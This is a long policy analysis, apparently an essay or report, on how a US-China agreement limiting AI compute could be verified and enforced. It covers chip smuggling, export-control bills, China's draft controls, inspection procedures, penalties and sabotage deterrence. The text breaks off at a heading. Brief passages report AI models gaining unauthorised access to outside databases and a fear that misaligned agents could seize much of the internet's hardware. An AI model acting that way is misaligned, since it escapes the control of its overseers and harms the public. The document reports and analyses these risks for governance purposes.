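Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from partial evidence such as court cases, sales contracts and what dealers tell reporters. Because they must also allow for deals that nobody noticed, their estimates span very wide ranges.

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for all years through 2025. The two estimates use different units and periods, but in each the high end is several times the low end. Epoch AI's range is about 1.5 to 8 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and its low end is close to the share of chips that Plan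 A expects to be missing after two governments have searched for them together.

News reports give lower bounds for shorter periods. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. It based this on contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals.

A single smuggling operation can be large enough to matter. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $2.5 billion would buy at most 80,000 of them, and fewer after paying for the rest of each server. That many H100s could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in about a year.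 The charges are not convictions, but few people now deny that large-scale smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) includes his full exchange with the chairman.

Whether this leakage counts as failure depends on the purpose of the controls. If the aim is to slow Chinese AI development, stopping most chips and making the rest more expensive helps a lot. But a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fail with a thousandth of the leakage, because 290 unrecorded H100s could exceed that limit in about 100 days.

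### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may soon write parts of the controls into law. On December 8, 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill contains three chip measures and that the House could vote on it within days. None of the measures is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

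The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The package would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. A later administration could not simply withdraw that requirement the way the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule.

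The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones, and would then restrict what companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron may sell to China. Negotiators softened the original ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies could service them with American permission. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the final version would still block several critical tools that China can buy now.

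The Chip Security Act, the most relevant of the three to verification, would require exporters to secure chips abroad with some means of detecting diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, or signals a chip sends in reply to a ping.

The ping would provide evidence of a chip's location between visits, which the present controls lack. If a chip sold to Singapore stopped replying, or replied too slowly to be there, BIS would know where to send an inspector. BIS can make few end-use checks, and the ping could help it direct them at suspicious buyers instead of choosing buyers at random. The ping would not show who was using the chip or for what, so a Chinese company renting it remotely would look the same as any other customer.

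The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, but the company's recent conduct fits Foster's account better than the association's. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Tracking processors through software on an honest customer's machine is much easier than tracking a chip whose owner has physical control of it and wants to hide it, so neither statement settles whether tracking would stop a capable smuggler.

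Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. It allowed up to a year before the main requirement took effect. It also called for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, so a dishonest buyer could move chips before a visit. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the criticism is sound. Even more important, the March text let the Commerce Department choose among verification options. If the department accepted company statements, the law would add little to the end-user statement that buyers already sign.

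Beijing objected to all three measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers its response in July, when the measures were added to the defence bill.

### China's draft controls

China has begun to develop its own controls. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. Of the 40, 14 would be banned outright and 26 restricted, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

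China's proposed export bans cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size, though the draft names none. Despite the word "implements" in that title, these controls were still a proposal. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that only a duty to register some transfers in advance has applied since October 16.

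A limit on parameters is easier to check than one on training compute, since anyone with the file can count them. It is a poor measure of how much work went into the model, however. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same text would need four times as much compute, and China's size limit wouldn't apply to it.

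Enforcement would be harder than with chips because the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits per parameter, fill two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The draft exempts technology that is already public. It covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore keep serving foreign customers from data centres in China while the weights stayed under Chinese jurisdiction. Beijing presents the draft as trade policy, but this makes it a kind of containment rule as well.

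China's commerce ministry said one aim was "ensuring that AI remains under human control", while Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. An analyst quoted by Chan sees it as a response to Western restrictions. These explanations are compatible, and the Chinese and US governments are both now considering when a model is too sensitive to leave the country. Chan adds that the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted.

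### Agreements among suppliers

Export controls work badly if a buyer can get the same product from another country, so supplier countries try to coordinate. The main forum for goods with both civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China or Taiwan.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of goods to control. Each then decides for itself whether to grant a licence and tells the others about certain sales and refusals. The arrangement isn't a treaty and has no inspectors or penalties. Members can't veto each other's exports, whereas its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, let any member veto another's sales to the Soviet bloc.

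Any single member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block an update to its control lists. Russia's membership has made agreement on new technologies very difficult since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several partners have instead adopted matching national controls on items such as quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. The American limits on AI chips were never a Wassenaar rule.

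A newer group excludes rivals and their friends. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains (PTI's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). iNews24's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026), a Korean report based on the *Financial Times*, lists Japan, South Korea, Britain, India, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the partners, with Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden expected to follow. The signatories promise to do more to protect AI technology that would give a hostile state a significant military or intelligence advantage.

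The declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The partners could use those groups to agree on how to secure data centres and share records of chip sales. They could then bring a common position to talks with China, but China would have had no part in writing it.

### Why consent changes what inspectors can see

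A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips breaks American law, but China has no duty to enforce that law or to declare its chips. China can also legally make as many chips as it likes. The United States learns about Chinese compute through intelligence, American companies' sales records and whatever visits Beijing allows.

BIS has had some success in getting end-use checks done in China. Chinese officials have to agree to these checks, and for long periods they prevented many of them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government kept blocking a check for 60 days, it would put the buyer on the Unverified List, which makes trade harder, and after another 60 days it could move the buyer to the Entity List. China then let more checks go ahead, and by December BIS had taken about two dozen Chinese organisations off the Unverified List.

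This is encouraging because a rival government accepted inspections in return for continued trade. But those inspections covered goods that American companies had sold openly. A buyer of smuggled chips has no licence to lose, and threatening to cut off trade puts no pressure on a factory that has stopped using American products. Chinese officials also have no right to inspect American data centres.

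Under a compute agreement, both sides would declare their chips, and an undeclared chip would be a violation wherever it came from. Inspectors could visit a Chinese data centre full of Huawei accelerators, which American export law mostly cannot regulate. In return, the United States would have to open its own sites to inspection. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement falls between export controls and a compute agreement, because states would accept inspections as a condition of buying chips.

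### Leverage or independence

Supporters of export controls think the controls strengthen the American position in any negotiation. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If China wants more compute than it can make, the United States can offer to sell it some in exchange for inspections. The controls evidently hurt DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

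Controls also create some of the records that an agreement would need. BIS already has licence files, technical definitions of an AI chip and experience with front companies, and the Chip Security Act would add the locations of exported chips. These records would be only part of a global registry, because they would leave out the chips in American data centres, which are the largest group in the world and the one China would most want to see.

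Critics reply that China will build its own industry and become harder to influence. According to Faisal, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its last quarter. It has also stopped selling the H200s it was licensed to export. When a Chinese company switches to Huawei, its new purchases no longer appear in Nvidia's sales records. If an agreement came later, inspectors would have to find the smuggled chips and also reconstruct the output of Chinese factories whose records they had never seen.

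So far Chinese production seems to have been a weak substitute. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is higher than his figure. That range covers several years, however. China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause of that effort.

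Export controls on chips have probably made China try harder to make its own, but the United States and its allies have so far let it buy many of the machines it needs to do so. The toolmaker ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. The MATCH Act is an attempt to close this gap in the controls. It could keep China dependent on foreign suppliers for longer, or it could end that dependence sooner by pushing Chinese toolmakers to catch up. The evidence doesn't yet show which effect is larger.

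The argument about trust is harder to test. Beijing's denunciations are predictable and are weak evidence of what it would accept. Chan reports that, after four years of American chip controls, the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety when China published its draft list. The controls haven't made talks impossible, but they give China a reason to suspect that any inspection scheme is another way to keep it behind, particularly if the tracking technology comes from Nvidia and the reports go to the US Commerce Department.

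Export controls seem useful for gaining time and for bargaining, but poor for verification. They become less useful for bargaining as Chinese chip production grows. If the Blackwell ban becomes law this month, its first 18 months will end in mid-2028. The US government could then offer to let the ban lapse in exchange for inspections in China, provided that Chinese companies still want the chips.

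## Who decides that the agreement was broken, and what follows

Under export controls, the US government writes the rules, judges who broke them and chooses the penalty. Neither China nor the United States would accept the other having that power in a compute agreement. They would need to agree on a procedure for judging violations and choosing penalties before either accused the other.

### From alarm to finding

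MIRI's draft sets out such a procedure in some detail. Suppose China has evidence that looks like undeclared training at an American data centre.

1. China notifies the United States and the agreement's Executive Council. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and 5 days to explain.
2. If the explanation doesn't satisfy China, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. The Council has to approve this by consensus.
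3. The United States must let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both governments must have approved the inspectors.
4. The Council decides whether there was a violation.
5. If there was, it can require more monitoring, make the United States give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

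Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They cut that to five days and say even that may be too long. If every step took its full time, inspectors would arrive after at least six days. By then, 10,000 H100s could have done twice the computation that the draft's strict threshold allows. It would be safer to pause the suspicious job on the first day and resolve the dispute afterwards. The draft already lets its technical body pause a monitored training run that shows worrying capabilities, and the same power would be useful for suspicious jobs.

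The consensus rule is a bigger problem, because the United States and China both sit on the Council and could each block an inspection of their own data centres. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. MIRI's draft already protects states from harassment by limiting inspections to 20 a year in any one country, so the veto mostly protects states that have something to hide.

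### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose inspectors monitor 500 sites, of which 2 are breaking the rules. Their test catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest sites. One round of checks would produce

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 real alarms

498 × 0.02 ≈ 10 false alarms

That makes about 12 alarms, of which only 15 per cent are real. Honest sites outnumber violators by 249 to 1, so even a small error rate among honest sites produces most of the alarms.

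A second check on the flagged sites changes the picture, provided that its mistakes have different causes:

| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| After a second, independent check of equal accuracy | 1.6 | 0.2 | 89% |
| After a second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1.6 | 5 | 25% |

A faulty power supply could make two current sensors on the same cable both give wrong readings, in which case the last row of the table would apply. A rerun of the site's declared jobs would not depend on the power supply. But inspectors who require both checks to indicate a violation would miss 19 per cent of violators instead of 10.

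How sure the deciders need to be depends on what they plan to do. A response is worthwhile if

chance the alarm is real × benefit of stopping a violation > chance it is false × harm to an honest site

After one alarm, the benefit has to be more than 5.5 times the harm. Pausing a single job for a day probably passes that test, but seizing the chips probably doesn't. After two independent checks, a benefit of one eighth of the harm is enough. However, someone who thinks a hidden training run could end humanity would conclude that a single alarm justifies almost anything, including an attack on a site that is most likely innocent, which is a good reason to write the standard of evidence into the agreement. MIRI's draft requires "credible evidence" before a state uses force but doesn't define the term.

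False alarms would also use up the challenge inspections. If the 500 sites were split evenly between the United States and China and inspectors checked them monthly, each country would have about six alarms a month and would reach its yearly limit of 20 challenge inspections in under four months. Clarification therefore has to resolve most alarms without an inspection. A direct line between the two governments would help. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.

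### Who gets a vote

At the IAEA, a board of 35 governments can find a state in breach by majority vote, and no member has a veto. The board can withdraw technical help, but for sanctions it has to refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto sanctions against themselves. Referral can work against other countries, but it is slow. An exile group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and referred the case in February 2006, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

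A joint US-Chinese body would be faster to convene but could easily deadlock. Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia had commissions where the two sides discussed complaints, but neither could outvote the other. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

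Scher and colleagues say that their Executive Council emulates the IAEA's board, but it is closer to a joint US-Chinese body, because the United States and China would be its only initial members and would decide by consensus. It would also have authority over the other member states, since the two governments together could order an inspection in any member state.

| | IAEA-style board with referral | US-China joint body | MIRI's coalition |
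|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a violation | A majority of the board | Both governments | Every Council member |
| Can the United States or China block a finding against itself? | No, but it can veto UN sanctions | Yes | Yes |
| Reach over other countries | All members | None, unless they agree | All members |
| What a dissatisfied power can do alone | Impose its own sanctions | Impose its own sanctions or leave | Use force, subject to later review |

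One way around the deadlock would be to let a ruling stand unless every member objects, including the one that won the case, as the World Trade Organization does with its panels' rulings. The United States has still managed to block cases there by refusing to let the organisation appoint appeal judges, so since 2019 a losing government has been able to stall a case by appealing to a court that has no judges. A compute agreement could let a technical panel decide whether a state broke the agreement, with the accused state's inspectors giving evidence but not voting, and leave only the penalty to politicians. China and the United States would then find it harder to deny the facts, even if they still blocked the penalty.

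No body yet exists to decide whether such an agreement was broken. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* covers the AI safety talks that the two presidents agreed to at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Those talks are a dialogue and have no power to rule on anything.

### What a violator could lose

The mildest serious penalty is to stop selling the violator new chips. Members could do this quickly, but the violator could keep training with the chips it already has, so the penalty is better suited to punishing a past violation than to stopping one in progress.

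Sanctions on trade, assets and travel are broader but just as slow. The Security Council imposed them on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, and Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. Sanctions between the United States and China would also hurt whichever country imposed them.

Shutting down the site stops the violation at once. Inspectors can check that the power is off, and the operator can turn it back on if the alarm was false. But customers also lose the service. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes how two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models that month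 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. No treaty was involved, but the episode shows how much a blunt shutdown can disrupt. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that decisions to block a model be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. The same rule would be sensible for site shutdowns.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* distinguishes these reactive measures, along with fines and seizures, from preventive ones that stop a forbidden run before it starts. One preventive measure is offline licensing, which Ammann, in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, describes as requiring chips to have a special licence in order to operate. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which several governments must approve the licence. It could work like this:

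1. The factory builds a lock into each chip that accepts only licences carrying the digital signatures of, say, three out of five governments.
2. Each licence covers a fixed period or a fixed number of operations.
3. Before it runs out, the governments review the inspectors' reports and sign a new one.
4. If too few of them sign, the chip stops.

If a site's licence expires unless the deciders agree to renew it, the accused can't keep the site open by vetoing an order to shut it. The licence also has to be short. A site with 10,000 H100s would have to renew every three days to stay below 10^24 FLOP per licence.

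Chip locks that need governments' signatures to keep data centres running could be used for blackmail. If every government had to sign, any one of them could shut down another country's data centres over an unrelated trade dispute. Requiring three signatures out of five makes that harder, but an accused state could then avoid the penalty if three governments kept signing. The penalty isn't available today because existing chips don't have such locks, and a determined owner might remove them if they did.

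### Force under MIRI's draft

The last resort in MIRI's draft is a "Protective Action". A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It should try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in an emergency. The state must publish its reasons, name the targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

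The attacker doesn't need permission. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Under the draft, a great power can therefore use force more easily than it can be inspected. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that clear rules make misuse less likely. Such rules may be better than none, but an inspection should still be easier to start than an attack.

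Their precedents include the destruction of Iranian centrifuges by the Stuxnet cyberweapon, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The promise not to retaliate has never been tested between nuclear powers. Inspectors also lost access to the bombed sites in Iran because of the 2025 strikes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty, and calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. A state that rushes to build a dominant AI may lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or may succeed, which leaves its rivals at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project. They could secretly sabotage a training run or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. Each state expects this,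 so none makes an open bid for dominance.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, based on what its spies think is happening inside the rival's facilities. A nuclear power retaliates only after an unmistakable attack.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this point. A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and judging by the one-in-seven odds in the false-alarm example, it would also attack harmless projects. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts the theory more generally. Sabotage may not achieve enough, because a developer can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy and may have another data centre.

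Containment also makes sabotage harder. The highest security levels are meant to keep out the best state hackers, and the defences that stop them from stealing a model would also stop many of them from quietly damaging it. A rival that could no longer hack in would have only missile strikes left. Combining strong containment with MAIM would therefore make the more dangerous forms of sabotage more likely.

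In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. They therefore expect threats of sabotage to come anyway, and think the right measures could make deterrence more stable. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested measures such as agreeing in advance on how a conflict would escalate, building data centres far from cities and making these centres more transparent.

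This is persuasive about the motive, but transparency is hard to achieve, and a compute agreement is meant to provide it. Inspections would give rivals better grounds for holding back, and the threat of sabotage would give a deadlocked Council some force. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests reducing the motive instead. Rivals might attack because they perceive American AI as a severe threat, even if it could never deliver dominance. The United States could lower that risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them.

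### When restraint is rational

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Whether this holds depends on what each expects to gain by racing. Take these invented payoffs for one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
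| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

Racing pays better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that a state racing alone expects to lose 2 in penalties, so its payoff falls from 5 to 3. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

4q > 3q + 1 × (1 − q)

which means that q must be above one half. Restraint has become rational for a state that thinks its rival will probably comply. The same happens without any penalty if leaders believe that racing alone would probably end in losing control of the AI, and Martin and Kelly's conclusion is easiest to accept on that assumption.

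For leaders who don't believe it, the penalty has to do the work:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that the deciders agree × size of the penalty

If the chance of detection is 90 per cent and the chance of agreement on the finding is 50 per cent, the penalty would have to be about 4.4 to produce an expected loss of 2. If the accused can veto the finding, the chance of agreement is zero, and the formal penalty deters nobody even if inspectors detect every violation.

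*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited." Such constraints are more modest than a halt, and audits of this kind already exist in an early form, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic. Audits would raise the first factor in the formula, but between rivals the second factor would still depend on who appointed the auditors and whether a government could overrule them.

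### When containment fails by accident

Some breaches are unintentional. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and predicts that such incidents will become more frequent. A company could also meet its required containment level in March and fall below it in April because someone discovered a flaw in its software.

The immediate response to a lapse should depend on the danger, and the penalty on how the operator behaved, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if the operator was honest. After any serious lapse, the operator would stop running the affected model, or move it to a site that still met the required containment level, until inspectors had confirmed the repair. An operator that reported the lapse promptly would face no further penalty, but one that hid it would be treated as a violator.

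MIRI's draft similarly requires a government that discovers a training run above the limits to report it and stop it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The nearest existing rule for containment is the EU's rule on serious incidents. Its definition of a serious incident fits frontier models poorly, but according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would likewise focus its penalties on companies that hide known risks.

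A company has to expect to lose less by reporting a lapse than by hiding it. If outsiders would discover a hidden lapse 30 per cent of the time, the penalty for hiding it must be more than 3.3 times what the company would lose by reporting it. Even without a fine, a company that reports a lapse loses the use of its model and has to admit a weakness to a rival government. An agreement could reduce these losses by requiring the company to report the bare fact of the lapse within a day and the technical details only after the repair.

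Deciding who hid what would often be difficult. In the Hugging Face incident, one team at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the security alarm. OpenAI would have missed a reporting deadline that ran from the day any employee saw a warning. But if the deadline ran from the day managers understood what was happening, companies would have a reason to keep their managers ignorant. The first rule seems better, with a lighter penalty for a late report than for a false one. Anthropic's missed case from January, which it found in August and then disclosed, should count as a late report.

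Governments could also pass off deliberate violations as accidents by a careless company. To deal with this, the treaty could let the Council station foreign inspectors permanently at any site that has a second or third lapse within a year, without having to prove that anyone meant to cheat.

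## Whether the United States, China and other states would join

Inspectors and councils can't do anything until states join. To join, the United States and China would each have to give up the chance to win an AI race that could decide which of them is stronger, and believe that the other was doing the same.

### When both sides would rather hold back

The earlier prisoner's dilemma assumed that a state does best by racing while its rival holds back. Leaders might see it differently if they thought that even the winner could lose control of the AI. Suppose each government would rather see both sides hold back than win alone. In this table of invented values, the first number in each pair is what the outcome is worth to the United States and the second is what it is worth to China:

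| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A government that starts racing while the other holds back lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3, and one that stops while the other keeps racing lowers its own from 2 to 0. Two governments that would both prefer to hold back can therefore get stuck in a race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare.

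What each side does depends on how far it trusts the other. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

4q > 3q + 2(1 − q)

so q must be above two thirds. A government that thought its rival was 60 per cent likely to be honest would race, even though it would prefer an agreement that both sides kept.

Verification helps because a state that finds out about cheating can start racing again. Let d be the chance that it finds out early enough to do so without falling behind. Then the victim of a secret race often ends up with 2 instead of 0, and the cheat often gets 2 instead of 3. Holding back is now better when

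q > 2(1 − d) ÷ (3 − d)

| Chance of detecting a secret race in time | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% |

Even very suspicious governments could join if inspections were good enough to reveal cheating in time for them to respond. That is a demanding condition, because a large cluster can pass MIRI's strict compute threshold within hours. A state would also need enough chips and researchers to restart its own AI development, and measures that make it harder to break out of an agreement also make it harder to respond when another state does. A state that had scrapped its chips and whose researchers had found other jobs might discover the cheating at once and still fall behind.

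Verification can't make a government want the agreement in the first place. Suppose American leaders are sure they would win, and racing is worth 5 to them whatever China does. Perfect inspections wouldn't change their minds, because the most they could get from an agreement is 4. They would have to think that racing was more dangerous than they had assumed. If p is the chance that racing ends in a loss of control, and they value that outcome at −20, they should prefer the agreement when

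5(1 − p) − 20p < 4

which means that p is above 4 per cent. If they thought losing control was no worse than being deceived by China, at 0, p would have to be above 20 per cent. Much of the argument about joining is really about these two numbers, and inspectors can't measure either of them.

### The letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, two months after the US and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing to hold AI safety talks, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of AI development. The letter is good evidence that some of the people taking part in the AI race are concerned about it. But employees can't commit their companies to slowing down, let alone a foreign government.

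Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in September. He writes that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind for two reasons. He says AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones in that incident, could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

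He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has since let in. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

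Amodei adds that the steps needn't come in strict order and that pacing doesn't mean halting training. His plan is therefore much milder than MIRI's draft. He also has a commercial interest in it, since Anthropic would lose customers if it slowed down alone, and far fewer if everyone did. OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits in November, so at least two of the leading companies now say they would accept some restraint if others did.

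*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His government had restricted some American models in June, so he doesn't object to every control, but Washington could impose and lift those restrictions by itself.

President Xi proposed a network for open-source AI. It could give many countries access to useful models, but it would conflict with strict containment, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. States could avoid this conflict by sharing only models below an agreed level of danger, but they don't yet have the shared tests they would need to do so.

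### The September summit

American and Chinese economic officials met in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, shortly before Xi's state visit. During these talks they held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. (Diplomats had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, without issuing a joint statement.)

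Both governments then published accounts of what the presidents had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council announced the same measures but used the term AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. So the dialogue's name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

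Trump and Xi agreed at their summit to set up an AI safety channel, but neither government promised to cap chips or training, declare data centres or admit inspectors. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes.

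The incident channel could be the most useful result, but the governments haven't settled its main rules. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

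A government also can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. If the channel had existed during the Hugging Face incident, Washington would probably have had nothing to report for weeks, because OpenAI's own leaders didn't yet know how serious it was. Each country needs rules that make its companies report incidents quickly, or most warnings sent through the channel will come late.

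Another weakness is that the dialogue is part of the trade talks, an arrangement China's commerce ministry explains in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). The dialogue's leaders, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, are both responsible for economic policy. The same round of talks extended a truce on tariffs and other trade measures only to January 10, 2027, and if the truce collapses, the AI talks could stop with it. But the two men can bargain over things that AI safety officials couldn't offer, such as market access.

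### What happened in November

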